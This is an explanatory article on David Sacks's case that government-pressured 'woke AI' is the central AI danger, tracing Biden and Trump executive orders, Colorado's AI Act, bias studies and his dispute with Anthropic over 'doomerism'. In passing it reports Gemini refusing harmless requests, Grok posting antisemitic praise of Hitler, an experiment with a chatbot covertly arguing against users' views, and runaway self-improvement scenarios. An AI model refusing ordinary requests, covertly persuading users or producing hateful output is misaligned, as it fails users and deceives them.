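# David Sacks's case that government-pressured "woke AI" is the central AI danger

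## What Sacks argues, and the events of 2023 and 2024 behind it

David Sacks, an American technology investor, was President Donald Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, better known as the White House "AI and crypto czar", from January 2025 to March 2026. He then stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Earlier, he was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace messaging company Yammer and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. He has criticized diversity policy since 1995, when he and the investor Peter Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, a book against political correctness at Stanford University.

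In office, Sacks argued that the central danger of AI is that governments will push companies into building systems that censor, rewrite history and watch citizens. This worries him far more than a superintelligent machine escaping human control, which he doubts is close. He and the Trump administration use "woke AI" for AI whose answers are slanted to fit progressive views on race, sex and identity. Sacks thinks the phrase makes the problem sound trivial. His own, broader term is "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that lies, rewrites history or spies on people to serve those in power.

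### The argument step by step

Sacks makes his case most fully in a podcast interview, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted on 3 November 2025. His argument there is roughly as follows.

1. State laws and federal officials press AI developers to prevent outputs that might disadvantage protected groups.
2. Developers cannot foresee every use of a general tool, so they protect themselves with a "DEI layer": filters or training, inspired by diversity, equity and inclusion, that change a model's answers.
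3. The layer withholds or distorts some answers, including true ones.
4. Meanwhile AI becomes the main way people get information online, and a personal assistant that knows everything about its user.
5. The people in power then have a tool for controlling what citizens read and for monitoring what they do.

"It's not the Terminator. It's 1984," Sacks told his hosts, and he called this by far the biggest risk of AI. He said that regulations prompted by fear of AI would give governments the control that people should fear. To protect against this, he prefers a market with many competing models, including open-source ones that anyone can download and run without depending on a large company.

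Sacks's argument covers two dangers, that chatbots will censor or distort information and that they will surveil their users. A chatbot could do either without the other. All the events Sacks cites concern censorship and distortion. He predicts surveillance but gives no example of it. An event fully supports his claim about censorship only if officials applied pressure and a chatbot's answers changed because of it. If a company skewed its product for its own reasons, that shows only that the harm is possible.

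### The social media precedent

Sacks expects AI to get the same kind of "trust and safety" departments that social media companies built to police content. He told a16z that the Twitter Files showed the "deep state" had worked with the platforms on censorship, and that this censorship was more widespread than anyone had thought possible.

The Twitter Files are internal company documents that Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, opened to a group of journalists that December. Matt Taibbi, Bari Weiss, Michael Shellenberger and others published extracts over the following months. The extracts showed that the FBI and other agencies regularly sent Twitter lists of posts and accounts to check against the company's rules, and that staff limited the reach of some accounts without telling the owners. Taibbi also reported that Twitter had honoured requests from both the Trump White House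 and the Biden campaign in 2020. He wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in Twitter's most famous decision, to block a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. In June 2023 Twitter's lawyers, by then working for Musk, argued in court that the documents did not show the government coercing the company.

*Murthy v. Missouri* was the better test. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to remove posts, mostly about COVID-19 and elections. A district judge sided with them in July 2023. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed the judge's order but agreed that the White House, the surgeon general's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms or done something close to it.

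On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that they had not tied the restrictions on their posts to particular officials, or shown that an order against those officials would prevent future harm. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun removing similar material before many of the contacts. The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, thought they had, and that the pressure on Facebook was plain.

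So the ruling neither vindicates Sacks nor clears the Biden administration. Two other events of 2024 support his case. In May the Court held unanimously, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Congress that senior Biden officials had pressed his staff for months over COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and that the pressure was wrong. He also wrote that Meta had made its own decisions to remove posts. Officials certainly put pressure on platforms, but it is much harder to establish how many posts were removed because of it, and the same difficulty applies to Sacks's claims about AI.

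### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Sacks told a16z that the order had "something like 20 pages of DEI language in it" and was meant to promote DEI values in models.

The page count is too high. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the section "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights" takes up about three. A looser layout would raise the count, but the section would still be less than a tenth of the order. Equity also appears among the order's guiding principles and in scattered clauses on health care and government purchasing, but these passages are far too short to make up the difference.

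Nearly all of the equity section concerns decisions about people, and those provisions don't specify how a company's chatbot should answer a question about history. Biden asked the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, told two departments to look at how agencies use algorithms to hand out public benefits, and called for guidance on hiring by federal contractors and on tenant screening.

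Two other passages come closer to what Sacks describes. The order defines "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its faults, and gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of a fault. It also directed the White House budget office to recommend that agencies using generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, have safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory" and other outputs. A developer hoping to sell to the government could reasonably have read that as a signal about purchasing. But the binding requirement for private developers of the largest models was to report on their training, security and safety test results.

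### Gemini's images

Sacks's most vivid example is what he calls "the whole Black George Washington thing". In February 2024 Google added a feature to its chatbot Gemini that made pictures of people. Within three weeks users were posting the results. Gemini drew Black and Native American men in eighteenth-century dress when asked for America's founders. When asked for a German soldier of 1943, it produced, among others, a Black man and an Asian woman in uniforms resembling those of the Nazi-era army. Some users found that it drew a Black couple but refused to draw a white one. Google turned the feature off on 22 February and restored it for some users that August.

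Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive in charge of search, explained the failure the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone asking for a picture of a football player may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable".

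On this account, Sacks was right about a good deal. He said the distorted outputs were no accident and "came from somewhere". Google's staff had deliberately adjusted the product towards diversity, and this led it to produce false pictures of the past. "DEI layer" is a fair, if hostile, name for the adjustment. Google says the absurd results themselves were a mistake, an embarrassing one that it withdrew within days of the complaints.

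The Gemini example does not support Sacks's claim of government pressure. He presents Gemini's pictures as a result of Biden's order, and the timing fits loosely, since the order came out about four months before them. But the industry had adopted this kind of tuning earlier. In July 2022, fifteen months before the order, OpenAI announced that it had changed its image generator DALL·E 2 to return a more varied set of people when a request did not specify race or sex. OpenAI presented the change as a correction for training data that skewed the pictures. The nearest thing to official pressure on Google is a set of voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. The companies promised, among much else, to prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias, which amounts to general encouragement. No known document shows an official asking for the Gemini tuning,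 and in March 2025 House Republicans were still asking Google and other companies for evidence that the Biden administration had interfered with their models.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's is the only one of these cases in which a statute places duties on the developers themselves. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024. According to National Law Review, he had reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect.

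Sacks said that under the act, a developer is liable for algorithmic discrimination if its model produces an output that has a disparate impact on a protected group. A rule or tool has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike on its face but produces worse outcomes for one protected group. The act defines algorithmic discrimination more narrowly, as a condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people on the basis of age, race, religion, sex, disability or another listed trait. The word "unlawful", which Sacks left out, ties the definition to discrimination law that already existed.

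The main duties also applied only to "high-risk" systems, those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision significantly affects a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or what that person pays for them. The developer of a high-risk system had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination, and only those arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses". Sacks asked how a toolmaker could know all the ways in which customers would use a tool, but this wording did not require it to know them all. A developer that supplied the required documentation was also presumed to have taken reasonable care, and only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

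An example shows what remains of his complaint. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. It passes 50 from group A and 30 from group B. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 set a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact, so this tool would attract attention. (Colorado's act has no numerical threshold.)

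Now suppose that the tool predicts who will stay in the job for a year, and that its predictions are equally reliable for both groups. Of the applicants it passes, 40 of the 50 from group A stay and 24 of the 30 from group B, or 80% of each group. But the tool relies heavily on commuting distance, and most members of group B live further away. In a federal employment case, the applicants would not need to show error or bad intent. The employer would have to prove that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and could still lose if it had refused an alternative that worked as well with a smaller gap. Accuracy would help the employer's defence but might not be enough, so an anxious employer might ask the vendor to adjust the scores until about 40 people from group B pass. Sacks is right that a law of this kind can penalise outputs that contain no falsehood, and that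 it creates a motive to alter them.

The employer, however, would be altering a ranking of job applicants. Sacks fears what a chatbot tells the public, which the act hardly covers. He correctly noted that its list of protected traits includes limited proficiency in English, which is unusual, but wrongly inferred that a model saying "something bad about illegal aliens" would basically violate the law. Poor English is not an immigration status, and an unflattering answer about immigrants, accurate or not, doesn't decide anyone's job, loan or lease. A landlord who pasted rental applications into a chatbot and asked it to rank them would have duties under the act, because it covers any AI-generated content used as a basis for such a decision. The chatbot's developer would also have duties if it had sold the product for screening tenants, and otherwise would have a strong defence.

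One clause gives Sacks partial support because it attaches a legal benefit to a rule about what a chatbot may produce. The act's list of technologies that are not high-risk includes software that answers consumers' questions in natural language, provided the software comes with a use policy forbidding "discriminatory or harmful" content. The act defines neither term for this purpose.

The exclusion added almost no protection. It lapses if the chatbot is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and a chatbot that plays no part in such decisions falls outside the definition of "high-risk" even without a policy. Another clause provides that nothing in the act imposes an obligation that adversely affects freedom of speech. Still, company lawyers tend to take every available protection, and a cautious one would have advised adopting the policy and then, perhaps, making the model comply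 with it, which is a small version of the mechanism Sacks describes.

Nobody ever had to comply with the act. Legislators moved its start date from 1 February 2026 to the end of June. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, alleging that it forced developers to give up objective truth-seeking for the state's views on matters such as racial justice. The federal government joined the case two weeks later. In its announcement the Justice Department (2026) attacked laws that "force AI models to produce false results", which is Sacks's argument almost word for word. It also objected that the act exempts AI used to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity. Its court complaint, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes, is more carefully worded and describes pressure on businesses that use AI and find disparities in the results,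 as in the hiring example.

Colorado then replaced the law with a weaker one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both bills, called the original "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and instead applies the state's existing anti-discrimination law to automated decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Sacks had argued for much the same thing in the interview, saying that discrimination was already illegal and that the state could pursue the business that discriminated without going after the toolmaker. The privacy group EPIC regretted the change and counted the duty of care among many important safety requirements lost (*Colorado Legislature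 Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

The chatbot clause also changed. A chatbot is now exempt from the law if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using its output in them. The clause no longer includes the condition about discriminatory or harmful content.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state attorney general's office filed draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Enforcement will start after the law takes effect. Under a court order of 27 April, which the state did not oppose, the attorney general may not act on any violation of the old or new law that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. xAI does not have to file the request until 28 days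 after the rules are final, and the docket showed no ruling on the injunction in mid-November.

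## 2025: how the argument became federal policy

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days later. It called for AI "free from ideological bias" (quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*) and gave Sacks and two other White House officials 180 days to write a national plan.

The administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July. Most of it concerns industry, including faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology and fewer rules. A small part addresses Sacks's worry about slanted AI. The administration planned to remove references to DEI, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI risk, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR report. It also wanted agencies to buy only from developers whose models were free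 of "top-down ideological bias", and to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Trump acted on the purchasing proposal the same day and on the proposal about states in December.

### Executive Order 14319

Trump's purchasing order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three examples of the problem. One is Gemini's images. In another, a model refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In the third, a model said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order treats all three as products of DEI, which it defines broadly enough to include both "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" and the mere "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

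Agencies may buy only those large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, whose developers follow two principles.

1. Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality: the model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

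The order is milder than its title because it allows vendors to satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A company that instructs its model to use the pronouns people choose for themselves can probably keep that instruction if it puts the text where users can read it. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so disclosure would not excuse a model that gave false answers about history.

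The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal purchasing, set out the detailed rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum issued on 11 December, three weeks late. It covers any language model an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The contract requirements also don't extend to models under a free open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies have discretion over image and voice generators, so the binding rules cover text even though the order's best-known example involved pictures.

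Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a "card" summarizing details such as the model's training, risks and test scores. Large developers publish most of this anyway. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and political bias test results. It can also ask about changes a developer made to satisfy any government other than the federal one, which would include changes made for Colorado. OMB advises against demanding a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

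OMB set no score a model must reach to count as neutral, so agencies have to judge mainly from what vendors tell them. Hickok (2026), in the legal site Lawfare, criticized the reliance on vendors' self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the fault within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. OMB also told agencies to describe the relevant terms as material to payment. That wording matters because the False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages from contractors who knowingly make false statements that are material to payment.

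Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Although the memorandum is guidance on "woke AI", it never mentions DEI. It restates the order's neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order.

### Sacks's part

Sacks had a formal role in the Action Plan, and reporting indicates that he was also closely involved in the purchasing order. An Associated Press article in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), traced the order's ideas to more than a year of podcasts and posts by Sacks and other venture capitalists. Sacks wrote on X that when "they" asked him how to define "woke", he sent them to Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for campaigns against DEI. Rufo said he had helped define the term and identify DEI ideas in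 the written principles that companies give their models.

NPR named Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as the officials focused on preventing another Gemini episode. Fortune (2025) put the two of them and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, "front and center" in the administration's push for faster AI development. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the event where Trump unveiled the plan. These facts don't establish who wrote which parts of the order, but it follows Sacks's public argument closely.

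### The fight over state laws

Sacks also wanted preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject. He had less success here, because it needed Congress.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version made the pause a condition of receiving a share of $500 million in federal grants. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing that provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment; she feared that the moratorium would block state protections for children and musicians.

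In October Sacks argued on *All-In* that without a federal standard, "blue" states, those run by Democrats, would set the values of everyone's models. His argument depends on developers selling much the same model everywhere. If a large state demands a change, a developer may find it cheaper to make the change for everyone than to maintain a second version, so a demand from California would also affect the answers Texans get. California's emissions rules have long affected cars sold elsewhere, and the same could happen with general chatbots. It is less likely with laws like Colorado's, which dealt mainly with uses such as hiring and lending, because the seller of a hiring tool can change the settings for customers in one state.

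Republicans in Congress tried again in November to ban states from enforcing AI laws, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They failed to get the ban into the annual defence bill. By then, a draft executive order had leaked that would have given Sacks "immense influence", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025).

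Trump signed the final version, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December, the same day as OMB's memorandum. He created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as the law allowed, to deny the states that had them some of their remaining federal broadband money. Officials had to consult Sacks's office about which laws to challenge, which to list and which grants to make conditional. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

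The order also contains a legal theory based on Sacks's complaint about altered answers. Federal law already forbids businesses to deceive consumers. Under this theory, a company that obeys a state law requiring it to alter a model's truthful output deceives its customers, and because it cannot follow both laws, the federal one overrides the state's. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on deception, to explain within 90 days when state laws would be overridden in this way.

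After nearly seven months, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal regulation would implicitly override a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement at most explains how an agency interprets a statute, and courts need not accept that interpretation.

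Whether a practice is deceptive also depends on what the customer has been led to believe, and the FTC's announcement refers to "undisclosed" ideological objectives. Colorado never required secrecy. A vendor that tells employers it has adjusted its scores to narrow a gap between groups has not deceived them, and it can obey both laws. The theory is stronger against a law that forces a chatbot to give the public false answers without warning, which Colorado's act did not do.

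In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations that follow what Sacks called the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation*, 2026). The White House (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The second request matches Sacks's point about toolmakers. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and could set rules for their own use of AI.

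Congress has moved away from overriding state AI laws. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft with three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting any state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted ten days later that no preemption statute had passed, that the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and that Democrats would control the House from January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December Congress had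 three serious bills on the most capable models, none of which would override stronger state laws.

### How slanted are the models?

All of this assumes that chatbots have a political slant. Most of the evidence indicates that they lean left, though the size of the slant depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, collecting about 180,000 assessments. People saw nearly all the leading models as leaning left, and in many cases Democrats agreed. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users noticed the difference. The method measures perception, so an accurate answer that sounds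 liberal counts as slanted.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, published a narrower test, of whether a model treats requests from the two sides alike. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request to argue for one party's health policy and a matching request for the other's. A model scored well if its two replies were equally thorough and willing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, two versions of Claude 94% and 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. All these models now have successors. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the grader, which is a reason for some caution about its own models' scores. A model can also pass this test and still strike most users as left-leaning when they ask it a direct question.

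The cause of the slant is harder to establish. In a 2024 study, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Five "base" models, which had learned from text but had not been trained further to act as chatbots, did not. This suggests that the slant comes from the later training, where a "DEI layer" would be added, but the base models' answers were so incoherent that Rozado called the comparison inconclusive.

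Even if later training is responsible for the slant, it's possible that nobody intended it. In 2024, Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT used standard collections of facts to train models to prefer true statements to false ones, and found that the models also came to prefer left-leaning political statements. Scholars told NPR that there was no proof any major chatbot had been deliberately designed to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones. Companies do sometimes tune a product on purpose, as Google did with Gemini, and Sacks could be right about particular cases. But these studies do not show that officials caused the general slant, and they give reasons to think it would exist without government pressure.

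### Does hidden slant change minds?

Sacks's fear also depends on slanted answers influencing people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this over a longer period than most experiments. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

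Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Secrecy alone does not explain the gap, because the open conversation was devoted to persuasion while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening. A slanted assistant would also have to wait in ordinary use, so the small covert effect is good evidence that a chatbot cannot quietly convert its users within a couple of months.

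The experiment is weaker evidence about Sacks's other fears. It concerned opinions on one policy and did not test what happens when a chatbot leaves out facts or misstates history. Readers may accept a wrong date or statistic if they have no reason to doubt it. Eight weeks is also too short to show the effects of relying on one assistant for nearly everything for years, or of a generation of pupils using the same few models.

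### The order as a form of pressure

Critics of the purchasing order said that Trump was doing what Sacks accused Biden of doing. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, told the Associated Press that the order was a "softer but still coercive" version of China's approach. China's regulator approves models before release and makes companies filter banned content. Trump used federal contracts, and Secreto expected companies to censor themselves to keep that revenue. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the plan "patently unconstitutional" in a letter to Google's chief executive and urged the company to fight it (Markey, 2025).

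The order's wording gives its critics some support. It names DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as ideologies that corrupt AI, but names no right-wing ideology. Two weeks before Trump signed it, Grok had posted antisemitic tirades and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed outdated code, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The order does not mention this recent and extreme case of a chatbot going wrong under politically slanted instructions. Days after the posts, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

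The administration replies that a government may choose what it buys. Trump wrote in the order that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately but has a duty not to buy inaccurate ones. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the FTC, called the requirements "pretty light touch" because a company can keep an ideological agenda if it discloses that agenda. He rejected the comparison with China because the order does not require or forbid any particular output.

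Much of this is sound. An agency that wants a chatbot to help veterans with benefit claims can insist on accurate answers, just as it can reject a badly written manual. The Supreme Court has long let the government decide what speech to pay for. But it held in 2013, in a case about anti-AIDS grants, that the government could not make recipients adopt its view of prostitution as their own policy. Applied to AI, the distinction is between the product an agency buys and what the company offers everyone else. (Punishing a company that refuses the government's terms, the issue in the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic, is another matter again.)

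Sacks's objection to state AI rules also applies to the federal purchasing order. If developers sell one model to the whole country, so that Colorado's requirements affect users in Texas, then the requirements of a customer as large as the federal government affect everyone too. If developers can easily make separate versions, the order need not affect the public, but a state's rules need not affect people elsewhere either. OMB allowed for separate versions by letting agencies consider controls that a customer adds to a standard model, but the order itself concerns how developers build their models.

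There is little evidence so far that the order changed what chatbots tell people. OpenAI said the day after the signing that it believed ChatGPT already complied. Anthropic's bias test came less than four months later, but the timing alone does not show that the order prompted it.

The FTC's proposal is harder to defend as purchasing policy, because it would apply to products the government never buys. A company that steers its model towards undisclosed ideological objectives could be breaking consumer protection law. Disclosure would again be a defence, and a company that promises neutral answers and secretly slants them has arguably cheated its customers. But federal officials would have to decide which answers are ideological and which are merely accurate, and they could investigate companies that disagree. In March 2026 the White House itself recommended that Congress forbid the government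 to coerce AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". If Congress had passed such a law, companies could have invoked it against the FTC.

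## 2025 and 2026: Sacks's attacks on "AI doomerism"

Sacks could be right that governments will misuse AI and still be wrong to oppose safety rules. If advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, people could reasonably accept more state power in return for protection, as they do with nuclear plants. His case against the rules therefore also depends on a forecast that AI is unlikely to escape human control, at least for some years. If that forecast is right, the rules prevent very little, and their main effect is to create the danger of state control.

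"AI doomerism" is Sacks's dismissive label for the view that advanced AI may cause catastrophe, and for campaigns based on that view. He was less dismissive in 2024, when he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "a potential successor species" and found it unsettling that OpenAI had made building it a mission. By 2025 he thought talk of imminent AGI was overblown.

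### The "Goldilocks" post and three forecasts

On the weekend of 9 August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had expected one model to pull ahead, improve itself and quickly surpass both its rivals and humanity. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he instead saw five American companies overtaking one another with models of similar ability, and open-source models offering 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He said people still had to give the models context, prompt them heavily and check the results. Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks", and later explained that he meant a middle course between runaway superintelligence and an empty bubble.

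He developed the argument in the a16z interview that November, which StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026) transcribes. Three claims there are specific enough to check.

1. AI does not set its own objectives. Sacks saw no evidence that this was changing, and he expected agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, to go astray if given broad assignments.
2. No model is pulling away from the others by improving itself. He did worry that the market might one day shrink to one or two winners.
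3. An automated AI researcher, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just predicted by 2028, may itself require AGI.

Many people who expect a runaway think it would start with an automated researcher. In their scenario, developers build a system that can do AI research and run a million copies, which design better systems until no human can keep up. Sacks replied that a real researcher chooses what to work on and changes course when a project fails. He argued that a machine that could do this would already be AGI, so it could not be the means of reaching AGI.

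This is a good objection to the simplest version of the story, but self-improvement doesn't need a complete researcher. If AI speeds up a human team's coding and experiments, better models arrive sooner and speed up the next round. The definition of "researcher" doesn't settle whether that loop will accelerate or die out. Sacks left the question partly open, saying "we'll see" and doubting that anyone could predict more than five or ten years ahead.

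### The October 2025 dispute with Anthropic

If the danger is remote, Sacks needs another explanation for why an AI company keeps warning about it. He attributes the warnings to regulatory capture, in which an established company uses regulation to keep competitors out.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech in October 2025 about his fears about AI. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find real creatures. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed the company for the rush of state AI laws. He told a16z that Clark's analogy was effectively an admission that the fear was made up, although Clark had used it to argue that the fear was justified.

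His main evidence was a report of what Clark said while taking questions after the speech. According to Sacks, a lawyer in the audience wrote that Clark had admitted both that laws such as California's SB 53 were a stepping stone to a federal approval system for new models and that making people very afraid was part of the strategy. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

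Sacks called the lawyer's account a smoking gun, but it is one listener's version of an exchange, retold by an opponent. The part about a stepping stone is plausible because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has openly favoured transparency first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes that sequence from the other side, as far too slow for the dangers he describes. The part about fear is weaker because Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sensational voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He gives alarming warnings himself, but that complaint is hard to square with a plan simply to frighten people.

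Anthropic denied the charge. Amodei replied in a public statement that the company preferred a single federal standard, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. (Its heaviest duties fall only on larger developers.)

The exemption matters because capture usually works through fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales but 10% for one with $50 million, so the law gives the larger company an advantage even if both must follow the same rules. Exempting the smaller company removes this advantage. An approval system would be harder to defend on these grounds. Sacks pointed out that a new model appears every three or four months, while some applications for chip licences had waited two years. A large company can survive such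 a delay, but a start-up with one product and a year's cash may not.

One of his hosts raised a different objection, asking why Anthropic was buying chips faster than anyone if it believed in the monster. Anthropic's usual answer is that others will build powerful AI anyway, so developers who care about safety should be at the front. This belief is convenient for a company that sells AI, but it is coherent, and the danger could be real whether or not Anthropic profits from saying so.

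The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sacks warned that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei said that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, conceded that big restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about approvals, since restaurants don't have to wait for a federal agency to test each new dish.

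### Money and motives

In November 2025, Sacks also blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in funding for work on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) to a small group of donors. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave the most, through his organization Open Philanthropy. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, quotes the organization's reply that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognize.

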